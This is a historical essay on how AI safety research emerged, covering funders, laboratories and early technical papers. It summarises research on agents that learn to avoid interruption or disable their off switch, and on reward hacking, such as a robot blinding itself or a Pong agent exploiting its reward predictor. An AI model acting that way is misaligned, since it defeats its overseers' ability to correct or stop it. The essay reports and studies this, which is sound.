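Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof that a system is safe shows that if the world meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm because the assumptions are false or the requirements were badly chosen. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Wiener had made the same point with his bottle factory, but Russell and his co-authors present it as a problem in software engineering, with a literature and a set of methods.

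The second half applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious method, which is to have each version prove that its equally powerful successor is reliable. For validity, Russell and colleagues suggest machines that work out what people want by watching what they do, a method Russell had studied since 1998. Security includes building "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts. On control, they ask how to design a machine that won't resist when people try to switch it off or change its goals.

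These long-term questions owed a lot to the movement. The document cites Bostrom's book repeatedly, along with Omohundro and at least six technical reports from MIRI. The near-term part relies more on mainstream computer science and quotes Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to arms. AI researchers who had never taken Yudkowsky seriously could now read about his concerns in a respectable journal, alongside work on operating systems and self-driving cars.

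### What the physicists contributed

Physicists were prominent at every stage. Rees helped to found the Cambridge centre, Tegmark and Aguirre helped to found its American counterpart, and Hawking and Wilczek lent their names. Physicists brought fame to the subject and also did a lot of organising. Tegmark in particular raised it with people who might have ignored an invitation from MIRI.

They also drew on the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of nuclear energy "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell and his co-authors use the story to argue that nobody should be very confident that superhuman AI won't happen. It shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own subject. But experts have also rightly dismissed many ideas, and people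 rarely retell those cases, so we can't judge from one famous mistake how likely the sceptics are to be wrong about AI.

In Puerto Rico, Tallinn preferred an example from the Manhattan Project, where physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. He called this the first research project on existential risk that he knew of. The example is a useful answer to people who treat every warning of catastrophe as religious mania, but it is less helpful as a model for outsiders, because the physicists who did the calculation were working on the bomb themselves. They also had well-tested equations, and nobody had anything comparable for superintelligence in 2015.

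Physicists contributed little to the technical work. Tegmark co-wrote the 2015 research agenda, but most of the problems it listed came from computer scientists, philosophers and MIRI. Only a couple of its more than eighty references come from physics. One is a short paper by Tegmark, which the agenda cites on whether the concepts a machine learns will still work in very unfamiliar situations. He later ran a research group at MIT that tried to make AI systems easier to understand.

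### Did prestige stand in for knowledge?

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, thinks famous people had far too much influence on the debate. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls them "expanding experts", people who have earned authority in one field and use it in another. Galanos writes that their expertise in their own fields is "undeniable" but their knowledge of AI is "questionable".

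The study is a chronology that starts from sociological work on expertise, follows the warnings in the press from 2014 to 2018, and traces their effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos concludes that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommends that governments include them. A chronology like this can show that officials repeated what famous people had said, but it is harder to show that the officials would have written something different if those people had said nothing.

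Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, followed this up by interviewing 25 AI specialists in Britain. They complained that hype could harm their research, since people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted exaggerating slightly to get funding, which suggests that real expertise doesn't guarantee a sober debate.

AI researchers may have been missing from the headlines and from the policy documents that Galanos studied, but the events of January 2015 are hard to reconcile with an "overall absence" of experts. Nine of the eleven people on the conference's scientific committee worked in AI. Russell was the first-named author of the research agenda, and leaders of the field commented on drafts and signed the letter. Russell also co-wrote the article that newspapers credited to Hawking.

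That reply answers only part of the criticism. Hinton, LeCun and Etzioni had signed a request for research on reliable and useful AI, which is very different from Hawking's statement about the end of the human race. In December 2015, LeCun still said he didn't want to talk about human-level AI, because he didn't know what it meant. Anyone who cites the signatures as proof that the field's leaders shared Hawking's fear is making the mistake Galanos describes, and is also borrowing the authority of people who may have disagreed.

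The founders' accounts also support Galanos on how the subject gained attention. Tallinn said he had set out to find reputational support, and Price offered Cambridge's name but said he was no expert. Many people therefore first heard the argument from someone they trusted for unrelated reasons, though that doesn't make it wrong. They often heard a cruder version of it. Tegmark complained that within a day of the letter's release, journalists were calling it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising.

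## How did safety research enter the machine-learning laboratories?

DeepMind's founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and OpenAI opened eleven months later. By the summer of 2017 researchers at the two laboratories, with some outside co-authors, had written three papers that gave engineers something specific to work on. The movement has a good claim to have started the technical field too if outsiders persuaded these researchers to take up the subject, but a much weaker one if they came to it through their own research.

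### DeepMind

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London. Legg had already warned about superintelligence in his thesis. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Shane Legg*, he had also worked at WebMind, a startup founded by Ben Goertzel, later of the Singularity Institute. Hassabis, according to a profile by Edge, was a child chess prodigy who programmed the best-selling game *Theme Park* at 17, studied computer science at Cambridge, ran a video-game company, and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

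Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. That August both spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference, where they got to know Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. *Neuron Makers*, an unsigned history, names Thiel's Founders Fund and the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing's Horizons Ventures among the early backers. Jaan Tallinn's part was smaller than people often assume. In reply to a forum post headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had missed the first round of investment and ended up with about 1% of the company.

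The movement helped DeepMind find money, but the plan to build general AI came from the company's founders. It is unclear how much the movement contributed to Legg's worries.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Google agreed but never published the members' names. The request shows that the founders were thinking about who would control their technology, but it didn't produce any research. DeepMind's first well-known safety paper came more than two years later.

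### OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investment company Y Combinator, published a two-part essay on his blog. *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Altman also wrote that as a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach a high score in ways nobody predicted.

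In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested, for example, that beyond a certain point developers should have to work on computers not connected to a network. By then he was clearly taking advice from the movement. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, and the others included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who still ran MIRI.

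Three months later, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email from court records. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", a line The Tech Emails Files also reproduce, and added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

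Musk gave his account of OpenAI's origins under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). He traced OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival ahead of AI's. He also complained that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

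Musk had an obvious reason to stress the original mission, and *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost his suit in May. OpenAI's account, that he left after failing to get majority ownership and full control, is no more neutral than his.

The emails are better evidence because they were written at the time. They support Musk on one point, his fear of Google. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders of OpenAI, recalled his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. That fear assumes a machine that obeys the dictator, whereas Bostrom was mainly worried about machines that obey nobody. Musk seems to have had both fears. The Verge's list of trial exhibits,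 *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, concludes that he largely drafted OpenAI's mission.

In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman, a former engineer at the payments company Stripe, recalls asking Altman what the new laboratory was for. Altman replied, "To build safe human-level AI". Brockman turned to two friends, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, to learn about deep learning, and got back in touch with two college friends, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. In the summer of 2015 Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss what kind of organisation could make AI beneficial. The guest list included Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Musk and Sutskever.

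A year later, all four of Brockman's friends co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other people. So the best-known technical agenda came from engineers who already knew one another, three of whom had taken part in planning OpenAI.

The movement was divided over OpenAI, which launched in December 2015. Musk explained that "we want AI to be widespread". Within a week Scott Alexander attacked the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), comparing it to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. He thought that if AI improved slowly, sharing it might keep any one group from dominating. But if a machine went from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to building a ring around the sun by 1 February, nobody would have time to work out how to control it, and publishing the design would let the most careless developer go first. The Future of Life Institute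 republished the essay.

### An agent that doesn't learn to avoid its off switch

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute wrote the earliest of the three papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Armstrong was also a research associate at MIRI (MIRI, 2016). The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

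Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time spent going out, working outside then earns an average of only 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes from outside. In another setting, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

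Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every action, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward just received + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward just received + γ × value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

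The factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so the agent learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Q-learning leaves the forced action out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safe in this sense, and that Sarsa becomes safe if it uses the action the agent would have chosen.

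They extended the proof to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and offered it as a counterexample to Omohundro's and Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The counterexample is narrower than it sounds, because it assumes that the designer gave the agent the right goal. They also showed that an agent which correctly allows for future interruptions may learn to avoid them. The safe agent instead acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This is close to building in a false belief, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that safety shouldn't depend on false beliefs.

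In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky still calls the paper "groundbreaking" and describes the problem as part of "corrigibility", MIRI's term for a machine's willingness to let its makers correct it. In this case, the research clearly drew on the movement's work. Armstrong had proposed an earlier solution, MIRI had developed it in a paper he co-wrote, and Orseau and Armstrong cited both. Machine learning supplied two algorithms that engineers were actually using.

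### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems* came out three weeks after MIRI's announcement. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", cases in which a designer has one thing in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. They used an imaginary robot that cleans offices to illustrate five ways this could happen:

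- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- *Safe exploration.* It should try out different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
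- *Distributional shift.* Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

Weld and Etzioni had worked on side effects in 1994, but their planner needed a programmer to state in advance what it must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid side effects without such a list. One idea was to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but it would then try to stop people from changing things too. The penalty might work better if it were based on a comparison with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, though standing still isn't harmless for a robot carrying something heavy.

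"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising an agent for having influence. Researchers already had a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. But that measure counts a button that cuts off the power to a million homes as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not press it. The paper described its five problems precisely enough for researchers to start experiments, but didn't solve any of them.

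Co-founders of Anthropic describe how the paper came about in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company published years later. Amodei and Olah were both at Google, and one speaker says the paper began as a way of putting off another project. A second speaker calls it "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers didn't take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. The second speaker talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, to build support for publication.

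The authors kept their distance from the movement in public. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". Karnofsky (2016) praised the paper the same day on Open Philanthropy's blog, in a post titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He mentioned, without naming them, that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of his organisation.

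### Counting the paper's debts

The paper's credits and references give a rough idea of where it came from. The table sorts the authors by employer, and the people they thanked by the role they were best known for in 2016. A reference counts as the movement's if it came from people at Bostrom's institute, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute, or if it is one of the Future of Life Institute's open letters. Bostrom's own book counts as philosophy.

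| | Machine learning and related research | Philosophy | Safety movement | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People thanked (29) | 19 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Grants (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| References (170) | 152 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

Some of these placements are matters of judgement. The one philosopher is Toby Ord, who also helped start effective altruism. The six from the movement are Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Marcello Herreshoff, who had done research with MIRI, and Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute. One of the three in the last column is Jared Kaplan, who was then a physicist. The 152 references also include some economics and law. The single grant came from the Future of Life Institute and supported Christiano.

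Judging by its references, the paper is a work of machine learning. Only about one reference in ten comes from philosophy or the movement, and the paper's heading for such work, "Futurist Community", covers 11 items. Among the people thanked in the paper, the share is higher, about a quarter.

The reference list probably understates the movement's influence, because authors who want to convince sceptical engineers have good reason to cite work that engineers already respect. Sorting people by employer also hides the most important overlap, which is that four of the six authors in the first column were advising the movement's largest funder.

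### Teaching by comparison

The third paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), was a collaboration between the two laboratories. It addressed goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, it's hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensors, but most people can recognize one.

Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

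1. The agent acts, and tries to earn as much *predicted* reward as possible.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its scores to fit the choices people have made so far.

The predictor gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the chance that a person will prefer the first is

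P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For instance, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one will beat the other.

With 700 comparisons from a person, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that received the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of *Qbert*. On the driving game *Enduro*, it beat the standard method because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

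No reward function existed for backflips, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them and land upright after one of the researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour.

People had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on endlessly. This was a small case of reward hacking, since the agent exploited a predictor that captured only part of what people wanted.

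In the paper, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* for the worry that machines might pursue the wrong objectives. They cited a long line of machine-learning research for the technique, and said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning, which cost roughly $36 in labour and $25 in computing for an Atari game.

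The method, later known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way of training chatbots. One speaker in *Building Anthropic* calls it "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the early language models weren't smart enough to benefit from it. Another says the work on scaling began in OpenAI's safety team, which wanted to forecast progress. These are recollections by people who now sell such models, and OpenAI had other reasons to build bigger ones. If the speakers are even partly right, safety research helped speed up the development of the technology that safety researchers were worried about.

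### How the authors came to the subject

The next table covers everyone who wrote the first two papers and the third paper's two lead authors. It lists contact with the movement separately from an author's own earlier writing, because someone who had already worked on the problem alone did not need to be recruited. A blank means the question is still open.

| Author | Contact with the movement | Own earlier writing on the problem |
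|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Joined a call about the Singularity Institute, 2011 | |
| Chris Olah | | |
| Jacob Steinhardt | | Essay on AI safety, 2015 |
| Paul Christiano | Wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky, 2013 | Blog on controlling AI, 2015 |
| John Schulman | | |
| Dan Mané | | |
| Laurent Orseau | Wrote with Armstrong, 2016 | Paper on agents that delude themselves, 2011 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Worked at Bostrom's institute | Report on making agents indifferent to changes in their goals, 2010 |
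| Jan Leike | Wrote a paper with Owain Evans of Bostrom's institute, 2016 | |

Amodei's career is the best evidence for the view that outsiders brought the engineers in. He heard the Singularity Institute's argument before he worked in AI, and four years later Altman thanked him more warmly than anyone else for help with an essay on the danger. Christiano had worked with Yudkowsky before he helped write either agenda. *Concrete Problems* names Steinhardt's essay and Christiano's blog as inspirations, so part of its famous list began as informal writing by two young researchers.

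Orseau is the strongest example for the opposing view. Five years before he wrote with Armstrong, he and Mark Ring published a paper on how an intelligent agent might fool itself about its rewards and presented it to other researchers in artificial general intelligence.

"Recruited" is still too strong a word for what the records show. A phone call doesn't prove a conversion, and Amodei may already have been interested. *Concrete Problems* had six authors. Records show how two of them came to the subject, and in both cases they lead to the movement. That makes the movement's claim to a share in the field hard to dismiss, even though there is no such record for the other four.

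### What the engineers took from MIRI

MIRI first circulated its own research agenda in 2014. The agenda was about how an ideal reasoner should behave, including how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, how it should make decisions when others can predict what it will do, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI hoped the answers would hold for any advanced AI, however engineers built it.

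The engineers kept MIRI's central concern about machines with the wrong goals, along with several specific problems. Reward hacking is a broader version of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The section on side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Armstrong's earlier work on machines that have as little impact as possible, and mentions the problem of shutdown.

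Amodei and colleagues dropped the ideal reasoner, and with it most of the logic and decision theory. They also dropped superintelligence, at least as a premise. They wrote that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers can study accidents without them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* combined the safety movement's earlier work with existing research in machine learning. The paper says that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable technical literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. The movement had contributed most on side effects and reward hacking, which machine learning had studied least.

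Each approach was risky. A theory of ideal reasoning might never apply to a real neural network, and a method that works on today's networks might fail on a system clever enough to understand and evade it. Even the engineers' list soon became dated. One of the speakers in *Building Anthropic* doubts that it contained the right problems and values it more as an exercise in building consensus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the list's five problems with real cases to find difficulties that a purely technical classification leaves out.

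MIRI welcomed the competition from *Concrete Problems*, which its newsletter called "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". That year MIRI also began its own machine-learning project, because future general AI might have a lot in common with present systems, as its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains.

The new agenda also changed who could take part. One of Anthropic's co-founders remembers asking in 2016 how he could help with AI safety. Some people told him he would need to be "super good at decision theory", which he wasn't. OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering.

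### Anthropic

By August 2016 Amodei had moved from Google to OpenAI, where he started a safety team. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes a press report that attributes the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

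The new company's founders told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that most of the staff had worked together before, and gave *Concrete Problems* as one of their joint projects. Amodei and Olah had been its lead authors, and its acknowledgments included Kaplan. Tom Brown, another co-founder, had helped write the paper on human preferences.

The founders were insiders by any definition in 2021, but several had started in other fields. Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years. Another had been a journalist, and resigned after his editors turned down his offer to cover AI full-time for double his salary. One of those who came from physics thinks newcomers took the danger more seriously because earlier periods of failed promises and lost funding had taught AI researchers to distrust ambitious ideas. Nobody worries about controlling a powerful machine, he says, without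 first believing that one is possible. His theory favors people with his own background, but it fits Russell's complaint that his colleagues in AI had never asked what would happen if they succeeded.

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that its purpose was to do the research needed to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then deploy them.

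## Did donors build the field, and did their money set its agenda?

AI safety had a donor from the beginning. Brian Atkins helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 and helped pay Yudkowsky's salary. But Yudkowsky had written his plan before there was an institute to fund, and donors gave fairly small sums for the next fifteen years.

### Thiel and Tallinn

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of larger donors updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Jaan Tallinn with $1,631,447. The list doesn't date the gifts, but according to *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel seems to have stopped giving in 2015. MIRI took in about $1.24 million in 2014, so Thiel's total equals about sixteen months of income at that rate.

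Thiel often gave by matching other people's donations. In May 2007 he backed a $400,000 challenge to fund the Singularity Institute's research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). In December 2010 he invited wealthy people to hear from eight futurist organisations, including the institute and groups that wanted to reverse ageing and build cities at sea. He promised to match up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimates that about 200 people came, which would have limited the match to about $200,000 per organisation.

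It isn't clear that Thiel thought he was paying for safety. A short biography, Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel*, describes the institute as one that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence" and mentions no danger. His gifts helped keep the movement going, but they are weak evidence that he shared its fears. Tallinn did share them, and he went on giving after Thiel stopped.

### Musk's ten million dollars

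In January 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." By his account, the researchers spoke up first and his money followed. But Musk had been warning about AI since the previous August, so the open letter can't have convinced him of the danger, though it may have convinced him that there were respectable researchers to fund.

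About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. The institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. The winners included Stuart Russell and some of the most senior people in AI: Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI; Manuela Veloso, a former president; and Francesca Rossi, who led the organisation behind the IJCAI conferences. Dietterich told Etopia News (2015) that many of the winners were AAAI members.

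The movement did well from the grants too. Bostrom got $1.5 million, about a fifth of the money, for a research centre on AI strategy and policy. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The Center for Applied Rationality, from the same community, got $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to a project on forecasting AI and would help pay for one part-time researcher (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

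Some of the winning projects look like ordinary computer science. Alex Aiken, for example, proposed software that would prove its own statistical methods correct. Others took a new direction, at least as the researchers described them. Dietterich wanted to build systems that notice when they are in a situation their designers never anticipated, rule out unsafe actions, and only then try to do their job well. He said the grant would "launch" this work.

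Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money and helped to run the competition. One of its staff, Howie Lempel, reviewed the applications with help from Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. Open Philanthropy thought that this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. If so, the terms of the grants affected what people studied, but by accident and in a way that the donors regretted.

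### Why Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Holden Karnofsky first heard Yudkowsky's argument in 2007 but took more than eight years to make AI a priority. He explained the delay in a September 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that any important topic has experts, and that if the experts on AI were ignoring MIRI, they probably had strong objections that they weren't bothering to state. He thought their objection might be the one he had raised in 2012, about building AI as a tool.

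In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues had no particular argument against the subject, but were mostly uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. He still expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, but the book won a lot of praise and Russell agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of them used his tool argument. After the Puerto Rico conference he concluded that the strong objections he had imagined didn't exist. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

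The best part of this account is Karnofsky's failed prediction. His organisation's reasoning about the open letter is less convincing, because it made the letter support the cause whatever its signatories believed. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) argued that if the signatories wanted more research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without meaning that, they weren't paying attention, which was also a reason to worry.

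In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He noted that few people at the existing safety organisations had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and said he would like leading AI researchers to take leading roles. Open Philanthropy had accepted an argument from people outside AI research, and now set out to hand much of the work to AI researchers. That year it gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

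Open Philanthropy took its technical ideas from two machine-learning researchers, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. The 2015 report lists five topics that they recommended:

- getting machines to learn people's values instead of having programmers write them down
- making systems better at judging when they might be wrong
- making their decisions easier for people to understand
- making them more reliable when conditions change
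- improving their user interfaces

Ten months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote, also covered changing conditions. On the technical side, at least, the researchers were telling the donor what to fund.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

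It was an odd safety grant, because OpenAI spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the main benefit would come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment.

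The same document discloses close ties between the two sides. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing a general grant.

Hoffman argued that OpenAI was really trading a board seat for a reputation for safety. Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI had significant income from other sources, which partly supports his argument. It also said that working closely with a leading laboratory would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk, so both sides could expect to gain in reputation.

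The grant probably didn't start OpenAI's safety research. Amodei's safety team was already working there, and the paper on learning from human preferences came out only three months after the grant.

### Adding up the money

A public dataset released in July 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of institutes. Each entry gives a date, an actor, a research subject, a source and a level of confidence. The dataset also includes a separate count of preprints on 23 subjects. The grants it lists total $763.6 million.

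The author warns that the number of events listed for a year reflects how thoroughly that year was researched, not how much happened in it. Recent years are much better covered because the author later filled them in from original documents. The author also says that any explanation of why one event followed another is interpretation.

The money figures need care too, because the $763.6 million comes from only 79 entries, some of which are a fund's total for a whole year. The table compares some of the larger amounts with other records.

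| Money | In the dataset | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation to MIRI | Missing | $1.63 million (MIRI) |
| Open Philanthropy, all of 2015 | $1.19 million | $1.186 million, in one grant (Open Philanthropy) |
| Open Philanthropy to Russell's centre, 2016 | $5.6 million | $5.5 million (Lifeboat Foundation) |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 | $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy) |
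| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 | $19.4 million | $15–20 million for all of Tallinn's grantmaking (*Timeline of AI safety*) |

Most of the individual grants in the dataset are right, but the totals can be misleading. Open Philanthropy's giving appears to jump from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but the 2017 figure falls to about $23 million if the OpenAI grant is spread over its three years. The dataset also seems to include everything given by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money and supports other causes as well as AI safety.

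Even Open Philanthropy's total is uncertain. In the dataset, its individual grants add up to $177 million, but its yearly totals add up to about $305 million. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the total at $336 million. By any of these figures, Open Philanthropy was the largest private donor, and it gave MIRI nearly ten times as much as Thiel did.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had paid out $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all. The exchange collapsed in November, and some recipients had to return their grants. The dataset compares the $18.7 million with about $160 million that the fund had pledged, but the fund supported several causes, so the difference doesn't measure what AI safety lost. The named grants were about 8% of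 the grant money listed for 2022 and 2023.

Governments began to spend heavily in 2023. The dataset lists about $339 million from them, including $159 million through Britain's AI Safety Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. Private donors are still ahead over the whole period, with about $415 million. The author concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which may be true of recent years. But many of the government figures are budgets for several years ahead, such as Canada's $36.5 million, which is meant to last five years.

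The laboratories also became donors. OpenAI has offered grants for research on the safety of superhuman AI since 2023, and an industry fund has given $9.2 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, could in principle outspend everyone else. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of its wealth exists only on paper, and that a recent $40.5 million round of grants went to civic engagement and workforce development. These totals exclude what the laboratories pay their own safety researchers.

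### Did the money come before the research?

If research on a subject began before donors funded it, donors probably didn't choose the subject. Funding that came first doesn't prove that they did, since the researchers may already have had the idea.

Governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, offers the best evidence of the donors' influence. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff thought that MIRI and Bostrom's institute had paid little attention to the misuse of AI by governments and armies. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that Bostrom's new centre was to work on "policy responses", and in 2016 Karnofsky publicly called for more institutions of this kind. To help fill the gap, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

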